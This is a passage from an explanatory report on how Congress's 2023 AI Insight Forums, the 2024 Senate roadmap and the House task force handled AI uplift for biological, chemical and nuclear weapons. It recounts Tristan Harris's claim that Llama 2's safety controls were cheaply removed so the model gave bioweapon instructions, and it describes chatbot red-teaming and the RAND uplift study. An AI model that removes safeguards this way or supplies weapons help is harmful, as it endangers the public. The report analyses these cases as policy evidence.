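# Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk in the Senate AI Insight Forums, the 2024 Senate AI roadmap and the House AI task force report

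## The forums, the roadmap and the House task force: who ran them and how they worked

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed-door meetings, held between 13 September and 6 December 2023, at which United States senators listened to invited experts on artificial intelligence. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, ran them with three colleagues: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. In May 2024 the four, who called themselves the AI Working Group, published a 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. By then the House of Representatives had set up its own bipartisan task force, which reported in December 2024.

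Most of this work concerned jobs, elections, copyright and privacy. Weapons were a smaller subject, though the eighth forum had "doomsday scenarios" in its title. The roadmap and the task force report both touch on the possibility that AI could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

Congress took up that possibility in 2023 because chatbots had improved quickly and some of the people building them were worried. On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a subcommittee that current AI tools could fill in some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed for bioweapons, "albeit incompletely and unreliably" (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would supply all the missing pieces and let many more people carry out large-scale biological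 attacks.

### The basic terms

Officials group these weapons under the abbreviation CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Amodei's warning concerned only biological weapons.

Uplift is how much more a person can do toward a harmful goal with an AI system than with the tools already available. The baseline is what the person could do without the system, for example with an internet search. Suppose that 100 volunteers attempt a difficult but harmless laboratory exercise, and 10 would succeed with a search engine alone but 15 succeed when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is five percentage points, or a 50 per cent increase, which a reader told only that "15 per cent succeeded with AI" could not work out. Uplift also depends on which baseline is chosen. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives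 large uplift to someone with no reference material, but none to someone who already has access to a library. Amodei was making a claim about the baseline when he told senators that some of the relevant knowledge "can't be found on Google or in textbooks".

Red-teaming means probing a system for dangerous behaviour before others find it. For weapons risks, the testers are often specialists who ask the model the kinds of question an attacker might ask. Failing to find dangerous behaviour is only limited evidence that a model is safe. Amodei called the science of testing AI systems immature, and said that it was hard to detect everything a model could do without first releasing it widely, which itself creates the risk.

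An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and modify it. At the same hearing, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars, but that someone who downloads a finished one can cheaply adapt it to a new task. His examples were online trolling and deepfakes, but the same problem applies to weapons, because a developer cannot recall a published model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Bengio proposed that governments stop companies from releasing more of these models.

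Chatbots also differ from biological design tools. A chatbot is trained on general text and answers questions in ordinary language, so the main worry is that it could help people who lack training. A biological design tool is trained on biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genes or organisms. Its users usually need some biology to understand the output, so the worry is more that it could extend what skilled people can do. Evidence about one kind of tool therefore can't be applied to the other, and a senator who asked about "AI" could have meant either.

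### How the forums worked

Schumer announced the forums on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, together with his SAFE Innovation Framework. SAFE stands for security, accountability, (democratic) foundations and explainability, with innovation as the "north star". The framework was a statement of aims with no draft law attached. Weapons received little attention. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer listed "a new age of weaponry" among AI's dangers and warned about foreign adversaries and domestic rogue groups. His one-page summary mentions misuse by "our adversaries and other bad actors" but names no chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. However, his initial list of forum topics included "guarding against doomsday scenarios".

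Schumer argued that ordinary committee hearings were too slow to produce the right policies for AI, and that the technology would have moved on by the time Congress acted. At a hearing, witnesses read opening statements and then each senator asks questions for a few minutes, often on unrelated points. Schumer wanted a new format in which developers, critics, labour leaders and security experts would argue in one room while legislators learned. The committees would remain "the key drivers" of legislation.

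Three briefings for all senators came first. The opening one covered the state of AI. The second, on 11 July, was the first classified briefing for the whole Senate on AI and national security. Schumer told colleagues in a letter that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would explain how they were using AI and what adversaries were doing with it. About 70 senators came, as Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says* reported, and the briefers included the director of national intelligence and the deputy defense secretary. For the third, Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*, named 26 July as the date and the future of the technology as the subject. (The Senate AI Working Group later wrote in the roadmap that the briefings had culminated in the classified one. That was the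 original plan, but the order changed.)

The forum speaker counts below come from the attendance lists that Miller (2023) compiled for the news site Tech Policy Press in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*.

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural forum | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses of AI | 16 |
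| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | 6 December, morning | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

The forums had 165 places, filled by 163 people because two people filled two each. This is consistent with the Working Group's figure of more than 150 experts. The group wrote that it had looked for companies of every size, hardware and software suppliers, academics, think tanks, unions and civil rights leaders, and that it had invited every senator and the relevant staff. The balance still varied between forums. Miller judged the national security forum perhaps the most lopsided of the nine, with two civil society groups and one union among many technology and defence firms.

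In the roadmap, the four senators described themselves as moderators who wanted experts to challenge each other. VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* quoted Schumer as saying that at the first forum the experts would talk "while senators and our staffs and others just listen". More than 65 senators attended, and the speakers included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Attendance then fell. Miller lists only two senators besides the four hosts at the doomsday session and five at the national security forum, although congressional staff crowded into the doomsday session.

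Speakers also had little time. The doomsday forum lasted two hours and had 17 speakers, which left about seven minutes each if no senator spoke. The fourth forum also lasted two hours, with 16 speakers, and some participants told Miller they had felt rushed.

### What the public can and cannot see

Schumer's office published his opening remarks at the forums, and the roadmap's appendix lists everyone who attended and links to their written statements. Participants also talked to reporters afterwards, and Miller's interviews are the fullest account of several of the meetings.

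No public transcript of the forums exists. The record consists of the statements experts chose to write, what some of them chose to tell journalists, and Schumer's opening remarks, published "as prepared for delivery". By contrast, witnesses at the July subcommittee hearing testified under oath and the government later printed the exchanges, so anyone can read what Amodei claimed and what senators asked him next. The lack of a transcript matters a good deal for weapons because a claim about uplift depends on its baseline, meaning what someone could do without the AI. A sceptical follow-up question is the quickest way to find out what the baseline was, and nobody outside the room can check how often anyone asked one.

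Senators from both parties complained on the first day that the meeting was closed. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and said he was disappointed that it was not a real, public hearing, according to Confino's *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Fortune, 2023). Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, did not see why the organisers had kept the press out. She also objected that the senators had "to sit there and ask no questions", according to Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023). Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, did not understand the secrecy either, but found the session helpful.

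Schumer answered, in Confino's paraphrase, that Congress needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field. He compared the process with the one that produced the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories. The need for expertise is a good reason to invite experts, but it does not explain why reporters had to stay outside.

The better defence of holding the forums in private is that people speak more candidly, and the organisers also made this argument. Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, told reporters after the first forum that the participants had "talked to each other unvarnished", and the Working Group also used the word "unvarnished" in the roadmap. There is some evidence for this. People who attended the fourth forum told Miller that speakers could talk more freely than at a hearing, though one result was that the head of Clearview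 AI, a controversial facial recognition company, took up a notable share of the time. Protecting dangerous information would have been a weaker argument, since the Senate had already held a classified briefing for secret material and the experts' written statements were going to be public anyway.

### Two documents that advise

Neither the roadmap nor the House report is a bill. Congress never voted the roadmap into force, and it does not require any company, agency or committee to act. The Working Group said the roadmap identified "areas of consensus" worth considering and was not a complete list of proposals.

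The group had limited power to turn its advice into law by itself. Schumer's one-page framework described it as a "gang of non-committee chairs". As majority leader he could decide what reached the Senate floor, but drafting belonged to the committees, each with its own chair and territory. After the last forum, Rounds told the press that it was time for the committees to step in. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reported Schumer saying in May 2024 that there would be no "huge comprehensive plan" and that different committees would turn parts of the roadmap into separate bills. This is why the roadmap so often says that the group "encourages", "supports" or "recognizes" something. "Supports funding" is a request to the people who control the money, and "encourages committees to consider" is a weaker request.

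House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced the House AI task force in February 2024, with twelve members from each party. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, led it. Like the Senate roadmap, the task force's report offers findings and recommendations that committees may take up or ignore.

Both documents make recommendations about funding, which Congress provides in two steps. It first authorises a programme by passing a law that creates or continues it and often names a sum Congress may later provide. It then appropriates the money by passing another law that lets the agency spend it. A programme that is authorised but receives no appropriation can do little, and a recommendation to fund work on CBRN threats can fail at either step. The roadmap called on Congress to authorise the National AI Research Resource, a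 shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, by passing the CREATE AI Act, and then to fund it. It also asked for money for parts of the CHIPS and Science Act that were already law but that Congress had "not yet fully funded".

### The executive order in the background

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the third and fourth forums and five weeks before the doomsday session.

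Several provisions of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI concerned CBRN weapons. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department on how they trained and protected them, and on the results of red-team tests. Until the government had written testing guidance, the reports had to include any results the company had on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use. The order did not require companies to run these tests. It set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as some biological design tools.

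The rest was work assigned to agencies. The Department of Homeland Security had to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, and how AI might help counter them. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether models produced output that posed nuclear, chemical or biological hazards. The White House science office had to write a framework for synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require their grantees to buy from suppliers that followed the framework.

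On 6 December 2023, almost none of this had been carried out. The companies' first reports were not due until late January 2024, and the Homeland Security evaluation and the screening framework were due at the end of April. Speakers at the doomsday session could cite the order's requirements but had no results to discuss yet.

A president can also revoke an executive order. Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and about a month after the House task force published its report.

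## Weapons risks outside the doomsday session: the other eight forums

Biological weapons came up well before the doomsday session, at the first forum on 13 September 2023. Tristan Harris raised the subject in an argument with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about Llama 2, an open-weight language model that Meta had released that July. Harris, a former Google employee known for criticizing social media, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group.

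The Washington Post reported, in a story reprinted by the Press herald in Maine, that Harris told the room his team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safety controls from Llama 2, and that the altered model then answered prompts with instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information online. The reporters cited two people familiar with the meeting, who asked for anonymity because it was closed. Meta declined to comment, and Harris said in a statement that the company had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'".

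The details of the exchange therefore rest on anonymous sources, but Harris has confirmed on the record that he confronted Meta. Harris and Raskin, in *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*, a podcast episode from the following week, talked about what it felt like to criticise the company's model in front of Zuckerberg. (Aza Raskin co-founded the Center with Harris and also spoke at the forum.)

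### What each man would have had to show

Harris made two claims that need different evidence. The first was that the safety controls can be removed cheaply. Another team could check this by repeating the work, without a baseline for comparison. The claim matters most for open-weight models, because someone who uses a chatbot on a company's servers cannot retrain it without the company's cooperation. Zuckerberg did not address this claim in his reply.

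The second claim was that the altered model gave instructions for a weapon. This is evidence of uplift only if the instructions were correct, complete enough to act on, and better than what the same person could have found with a search engine. The reporters don't mention a specialist checking the output or anyone comparing it with search results. A language model whose refusals have been removed will answer almost any question fluently, whether or not the answer is right, and wrong instructions could even set an attacker back.

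Zuckerberg was also claiming that uplift was about zero. He could not support that claim just by showing that the facts exist somewhere online. Facts about weapons may be scattered across many documents, some of them wrong, and an untrained person may not know which to trust. A chatbot can gather them, put them in plain words and answer follow-up questions.

Take the earlier example of the 100 volunteers, 10 of whom succeed with a search engine alone. If the stripped model leaves that number at 10, Zuckerberg is right, however alarming the model's answers look. If the number rises, he is wrong, even if every sentence the model wrote is on a website somewhere. Neither man is reported to have cited a test of this kind. (Researchers have since run uplift experiments, which the next section takes up.)

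On the evidence available that September, Zuckerberg was probably closer to the truth about Llama 2. Amodei had told senators in July that the help from current AI tools was incomplete and unreliable, and Llama 2 was weaker than the best closed models. But Harris had the stronger argument about safeguards. If someone can remove them for a few hundred dollars, the developer can't rely on them in a more capable successor, and the "already online" defence gets weaker as models learn to do more than repeat what is online.

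Another speaker that day, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that GPT-4's good results on the medical school admission test did not make it suitable for medical use, and that someone would have to evaluate it in a health care setting. She was not talking about weapons, but both men could have used the same argument. A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little help to a person in a laboratory, and only a test of people using it there would show whether it helps.

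### Zuckerberg's case for open models

Zuckerberg's prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), did not mention weapons but gave four reasons for publishing models. He argued that American companies should set the standard the world uses, since the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi, and that Meta could build in safeguards. He also said that open software is generally thought to be more secure, because more people look for faults and share the fixes, and that open models give more people and businesses access to the technology.

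Only the arguments about safeguards and security bear on weapons, and Harris's demonstration is a problem for both. Zuckerberg's safeguards included red-teaming, fine-tuning (further training that shapes how a model responds) and extra filters that cloud providers would add to the systems "most people will actually use". But someone who wants a weapon can undo the fine-tuning and run the model on a private machine without the filters. Zuckerberg also listed careful selection of training data, which is harder to get around because a model can't easily reproduce material it wasn't trained on.

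The comparison with open software has a similar weakness. When volunteers find a security flaw in web server software, server owners install the fix to protect themselves. Someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer version.

Zuckerberg said Meta would reconsider its approach if AI systems got "close to the level of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. That is a very high threshold for weapons risk, because a model could help an untrained person with one dangerous laboratory procedure while remaining worse than people at most other things.

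Sam Altman of OpenAI, which kept its leading models closed, was more flexible when he spoke to reporters. He said some things were fine to release openly but others in future might not be, and that developers would need to evaluate models as they went. An open-weight model has to be evaluated before release, including without its safeguards, because Harris's team showed how quickly they could be removed.

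Little of this reached the official record. Schumer told reporters outside the room that participants had raised "doomsday scenarios", but he named no weapon. The Senate AI Working Group later summarised the day in the roadmap as a discussion of the workforce, national security, elections and health care. If the exchange took place during the three-hour morning session, when other senators had to stay silent, only Schumer, as moderator, could have asked Harris who had checked the instructions.

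### The innovation forum: Tegmark and Andreessen

The second forum, six weeks later, brought together people who disagreed much more sharply about regulation. One of them was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from new technology. In March 2023 the institute had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.

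Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, warned of mass casualties and human extinction but did not name any chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that someone might make with AI's help. He was describing the danger of AI that people could no longer control. He sorted AI into narrow systems built for one task, general-purpose systems that people can control, and "superintelligence", which he thought people could not control. He argued that the first two could deliver nearly all the benefits.

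Tegmark's recommendations would still have affected weapons risk. He wanted developers of highly capable general-purpose systems to obtain an independent audit and a licence before deployment, with the burden of proof on the developer. The audit would assess the risk of publishing a model's weights, which he called "an irreversible act", and the licence could restrict publication. Such a rule might have covered Llama 2's successors. He also asked for large purchases of computing power to be registered, for developers to be liable, and for federal money for countermeasures against malicious use.

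Tegmark's licensing scheme is weaker for biological design tools. These are narrow systems in his sense, and he would have required licences for narrow systems only if developers intended them for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. He also thought existing rules might be enough for many narrow systems. A protein-design model intended for medical research could therefore go unlicensed even if a skilled person could use it to cause harm. Tegmark was writing mainly about loss of control, and a rule designed for that problem may not cover misuse.

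Marc Andreessen was on the opposite side. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The week before the forum, he published a "techno-optimist manifesto" that, in Miller's description, appeared to equate AI regulation with murder. The reasoning is that if AI is slowed down, people it would have saved will die. Miller reported that the greatest tension at the forum was over how much regulation was reasonable, although Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology did not find the disagreement insurmountable.

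Tegmark answered this kind of argument with the example of nuclear power. He wrote that the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so weak oversight had deprived the country of a clean source of energy. AI, he argued, could suffer the same fate after a catastrophe. This is a good answer to someone who cares only about innovation, but it depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and Tegmark offered no estimate. The manifesto's argument has the same gap when applied to weapons, because whether a test is worth delaying a medical model by a month depends on how much the model would help an attacker.

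Open models came up at this forum too. Miller's list of topics includes the need to balance national security concerns against the commercial opportunity that open models offered American firms. The four senators' summary of the forum in the roadmap, however, focused on federal research funding.

### Open models and liability in November

The argument over open models resumed on 8 November at the sixth forum, on privacy and liability, and was surprisingly calm. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, told Miller that he had expected people to present open models as a national security threat. He thought AI did pose future security risks, but called the idea that they were tied to open models a "red herring". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that open and proprietary models both carry risks, and that the useful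 question was what responsible release looks like.

Surman was right that closed models carry risks too, but Harris's demonstration was about a risk specific to open models, which anyone can retrain. Neither Harris nor Zuckerberg spoke at the sixth forum, which may help explain why the discussion was calm. The same disagreement was much sharper on 6 December.

The liability half of that forum is linked to weapons through one participant's organisation. Mackenzie Arnold was head of strategy at the Legal Priorities Project, a research group that later became the Institute for Law & AI. The institute has recommended that Congress hold AI developers, and some companies that deploy their models, strictly liable for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also wanted strong incentives to protect model weights from theft, and a duty to test for capabilities that people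 could misuse.

Under strict liability, a victim need not prove that the developer was careless, but would normally still have to show that the AI contributed to the harm. The developer could then answer, as Zuckerberg did, that the attacker would have found the information anyway. A court would have to decide after an attack whether the AI gave the attacker uplift, with no comparison group. Liability also deters companies by making them pay for harm, and a biological attack could cost far more than any company could pay. Liability could encourage developers to test, but it would be a poor substitute for testing.

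Weapons do not appear in Miller's accounts of the forums on the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, or transparency and copyright. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who spoke at the fourth forum, had worried that Biden's new executive order would affect the discussion, but she told Miller that "it did not at all".

### The national security forum

The last forum began at 3 p.m. on 6 December, a few hours after the doomsday session. Its 21 speakers included a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, but Schumer had not intended it as a discussion of weapons. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*, he told the Senate that day that the morning would deal with long-term risks and doomsday scenarios, and the afternoon with how AI could strengthen national security and "the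 risks if we fall behind the Chinese government".

The afternoon largely followed that plan. In opening remarks of roughly 450 words, Schumer referred to China, its government or its investors eight times, by Miller's count. He directed his first few questions to Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, about why the country needed AI for defence and intelligence. Schmidt and most of the technology companies asked for more government money to speed up development. In the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*, attendees similarly described a session about investing enough to keep up with China and keeping companies in the United States. Miller lists "nuclear and bioweapons" among the morning's topics but not the afternoon's.

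Many of the speakers' written statements began with American military strength. *AI an Essential National Security Asset* (McMillan, 2023) opened with the former Los Alamos director's warning that the United States must lead in AI or fall behind in a field "crucial to future conflicts". *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (Shanahan, 2023) opened with his experience setting up and leading two Defense Department organisations for putting AI into service. *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen* began with his career, including a post as director of strategy and policy at the Defense Department.

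The companies had more specific requests. In *Brandon Tseng's statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum*, Tseng (2023), president of the defence company Shield AI, asked for "appropriate regulatory waivers" for national security AI, stable funding and contracting reform. In *Scott Philips Statement to U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Philips (2023), technology chief of the defence firm Vannevar Labs, was interested in measuring whether American exercises and diplomacy in the Pacific were "moving the needle", and how adversaries and allies saw them.

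These are mostly arguments for buying and using AI, and none is a claim that AI could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, told Miller that nobody had proposed adopting AI carelessly and that the question was how to scale it up quickly and responsibly. Two civil liberties groups and a union were also concerned with how American agencies would use AI, and pressed for tighter limits on that use.

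The official summaries have the same emphasis. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, named three points of consensus: that American leadership in AI strengthens national security, that keeping it requires more investment in the defence AI industry, and that China is the only serious competitor. He did not mention chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. The four senators' summary of the forum in the roadmap covers intelligence, cyber operations, drones and fighter jets, and does not mention such misuse either. Their national security recommendations do warn about AI and bioweapons, so that warning reflects something other than the summary of this forum.

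The scheduling may partly explain the silence in the summaries. Participants had discussed biological weapons that morning, and organisers may have seen no reason to repeat the subject. But no speaker appeared at both sessions, and apart from the four hosts, Miller lists no senator who attended both. Senators who came to only one session missed either the biosecurity experts, who spoke in the morning, or the former head of a weapons laboratory, who spoke in the afternoon.

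### Two nuclear questions

Participants in the forums fairly often compared AI to nuclear technology. Attendees at the first forum broadly agreed that the world might need an AI agency modelled on nuclear regulators, and Tegmark used Three Mile Island as a comparison. These comparisons are about how to govern AI and don't address how AI affects the risk from nuclear weapons. That risk involves two separate problems, which need different evidence and remedies.

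One risk is that AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Like the example Harris raised, this is a question of uplift, but the baseline is different. The hardest part of making a bomb is obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large facilities or theft, and a chatbot cannot supply the material. AI is therefore much more likely to help a government or a well-funded programme than a lone amateur. Some of the design information is also classified, so Zuckerberg's reply that it is all on the internet would not apply to it. A model trained on public text would not have been trained on that information either, but the concern is that it might piece together from public sources something the government keeps secret.

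A company cannot test for this alone, because its staff don't have the classified information needed to check the model's answers. This is one reason why Biden told the Department of Energy to build tests for nuclear risks in AI models, and why the roadmap asked for money for testbeds at the NNSA, the part of that department responsible for nuclear weapons.

The other problem is the use of AI to command existing weapons. A nuclear-armed government could use AI to detect a missile attack, to advise commanders or, in the extreme case, to launch. The danger is that a system reports an attack that isn't happening, or that officials with minutes to decide trust its advice too readily. Uplift is the wrong measure of this risk because no outsider is misusing the AI. The remedies are thorough testing of the military's own systems and rules about human control. Filters that stop a chatbot from discussing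 bomb design address a separate problem, the spread of weapons knowledge, and neither set of safeguards can replace the other.

Neither problem appears in Miller's list of the afternoon's topics, in the Washington Examiner's report or in Schumer's closing remarks. In Miller's account, Matthew Biggs, president of a union of professional and technical engineers, came closest when he said that humans, rather than AI, should be involved in all decisions about national and homeland security. That principle would cover a nuclear launch, though Miller does not report Biggs giving that example.

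The debate about exemptions also matters for nuclear command. The American Civil Liberties Union's written statement objected to a "two-tiered approach", with firm safeguards for most agencies and sweeping exceptions for defence and intelligence. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, listed such exemptions in existing law and in Biden's order. Both groups were concerned mainly with civil rights. But an AI system in nuclear command would be a national security system, so it would be among the first to be covered by such an exemption, or by the regulatory waivers that Tseng wanted. In the roadmap, the four senators asked committees to consider writing parts of the Pentagon's policy on fully autonomous lethal weapons into law. That could limit some military uses of AI, but the subject is broader than nuclear command.

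## The biological weapons evidence given to the December 2023 session

The doomsday session heard a specialist's verdict on what chatbots had written, which, as far as reporters could tell, Harris's argument with Zuckerberg in September had lacked. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023) summarised ten months of work with AI developers on whether their chatbots could help someone cause harm with biology. Anthropic had hired Gryphon, a biosecurity research company, to spend more than 150 hours red-teaming its chatbot, Claude, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023).

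Gryphon's staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology. They wrote several dozen questions about what a person would need to know at each stage of making and using a biological weapon. A chatbot's answer to a question can vary, so they asked each question at least ten times.

Casagrande reported that the best models could give useful, accurate and detailed information about every stage. They could help an experienced scientist with subjects that scientists don't formally study, and help a less experienced one choose and troubleshoot laboratory procedures. A team member who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic found the models' advice on common problems with that virus to be at postdoctoral level. Casagrande wrote that he was "surprised and dismayed" by how capable the models were.

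He also wrote that they often made mistakes or invented answers, but got almost all the questions right "at least sometimes" and some critical ones nearly always.

### What "at least sometimes" means

"At least sometimes" is a weaker finding than it sounds, because a model that is usually wrong can still qualify. If a model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The model would therefore have about an 89 per cent chance of giving at least one right answer and counting as accurate "at least sometimes".

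The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of steps in a project. Casagrande's summary of the questions covers seven topics, from the choice of agent to the effect of an attack. If a project has seven steps and the advice is right 90 per cent of the time at each, the chance that all the advice is right is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. If the advice is right 20 per cent of the time at each step, the chance is about 1 in 78,000.

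Someone who asks the same 20 per cent model each question ten times, and can recognise the right answer, has an 89 per cent chance of getting through each step and about a 45 per cent chance of getting through all seven. The whole difference between 45 per cent and 1 in 78,000 comes from the user's ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. An unreliable chatbot is therefore much more useful to an expert than to a novice, although most of the public warnings were about novices.

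These figures are illustrations, since Casagrande gave no percentages. Errors also matter less in real projects than in the calculation, because people can repeat a failed experiment, check an answer against a textbook, or use the chatbot only for the step they are stuck on. Even a novice can ask the same question several times and pick the most common answer if the wrong answers are all different, but this doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

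Ten attempts are also too few to measure reliability well. If a model gets two out of ten right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

### The comparison with older models

Gryphon's other test, done with the developers, used versions of the models that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier. It involved far more attempts, with more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. The simulated older versions were "significantly less able" to answer.

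Casagrande based his forecast on a comparison with the previous year. He wrote that his team would probably have concluded then that the risk was low, because the models of that time did not understand scientific concepts. In another year, models that could "truly aid misuse" might already be available. He thought the current models made too many errors to help plan a multi-step scientific project, but he predicted more firmly that, on current trends and "unless prevented", the next year's models would not have that problem.

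Because of the large number of attempts, the improvement was unlikely to be luck, but that number gives little indication of how big the improvement was. If each question was asked 10,000 times, a difference of less than two percentage points would be statistically significant. Senators could not tell from the statement whether the models had improved from 20 per cent to 22 per cent or to 80 per cent. Even a large improvement in one year would not have shown that another would follow the next year.

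Casagrande wrote that red-teaming alone could not establish whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a chatbot was a better source for it than a search engine or a library. He called it "a major shortcoming" that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to find out how much the models helped. Alexander Titus, another speaker at the session, called for baselines for the same reason. Gryphon's work was good evidence that the models held dangerous knowledge, but it did not show how much they would help an attacker. Casagrande could share only a high-level summary in public, so outsiders could not grade the models' answers themselves.

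### The RAND experiment, before and after publication

Casagrande could offer only one comparison with a baseline, an experiment by RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, in collaboration with Gryphon. Several teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. By his account, the teams with a chatbot planned the operational side "significantly better", but there was no significant difference on the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams.

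Three weeks earlier, a Semafor reporter had noted that RAND's final results were still unreleased and argued that there was not yet enough evidence that chatbots would increase the risk of bioterrorism. Senators could not check the preview Casagrande gave them.

RAND published the results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three people played the attackers. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two unnamed chatbots, A or B. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

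The main measure, viability, was the square root of the product of the biological and operational scores. This penalises lopsided plans, which makes sense because an attack with a good delivery plan but no working agent would fail. A plan that scores 3 on both gets a 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2.

| Average score out of 9 | Internet only | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Both chatbots | p-value, both chatbots against internet only |
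|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 0.37 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 | 0.41 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 | 0.64 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these is close to that. Casagrande was right that the teams with chatbots scored higher on operations, but the published difference was slight, at 0.31 points, and was not statistically significant, as he had told senators it was.

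Mouton and colleagues do not mention his version or explain the difference. He may have been thinking of chatbot A alone, since its teams beat the internet-only teams by 0.88 points on operations and did at least as well in every scenario, but that gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). He may also have seen early scores. The experts rescored the plans after a two-day meeting, which lowered the scores by more than half a point on average. With four teams in each group, a few changed scores could determine whether a result was statistically significant. Or he may have used "significantly" in its everyday sense, though that is less likely, because he used the same word about the scientific side in the same sentence.

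Casagrande was well placed to see early results because Gryphon helped design the exercise and supplied 18 of the 45 researchers who played attackers, as well as two of the eight experts who scored the plans.

The published result is also weaker evidence of safety than it may look. Mouton and colleagues calculated that they could have detected a difference of about one point in viability, more than a quarter of the internet-only average. To detect the 0.22-point gap they saw, they would have needed ten times as many teams. The composition of the teams seemed to matter more than the chatbots. An extra team of skilled chatbot users without biological or operational expertise scored highest, mainly by reading academic papers.

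RAND also left the chatbots' safeguards in place, and chatbot A refused many detailed questions, so the experiment can't show what a model stripped of its safeguards, like the one Harris described, would add. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, because the teams only wrote plans, RAND may have overstated its results when it concluded that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. RAND was more careful in the report itself, where it acknowledged that the results could not disprove the existence of risk.

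No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, with or without a chatbot. That fits the historical record, in which 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon.

### OpenAI's trial

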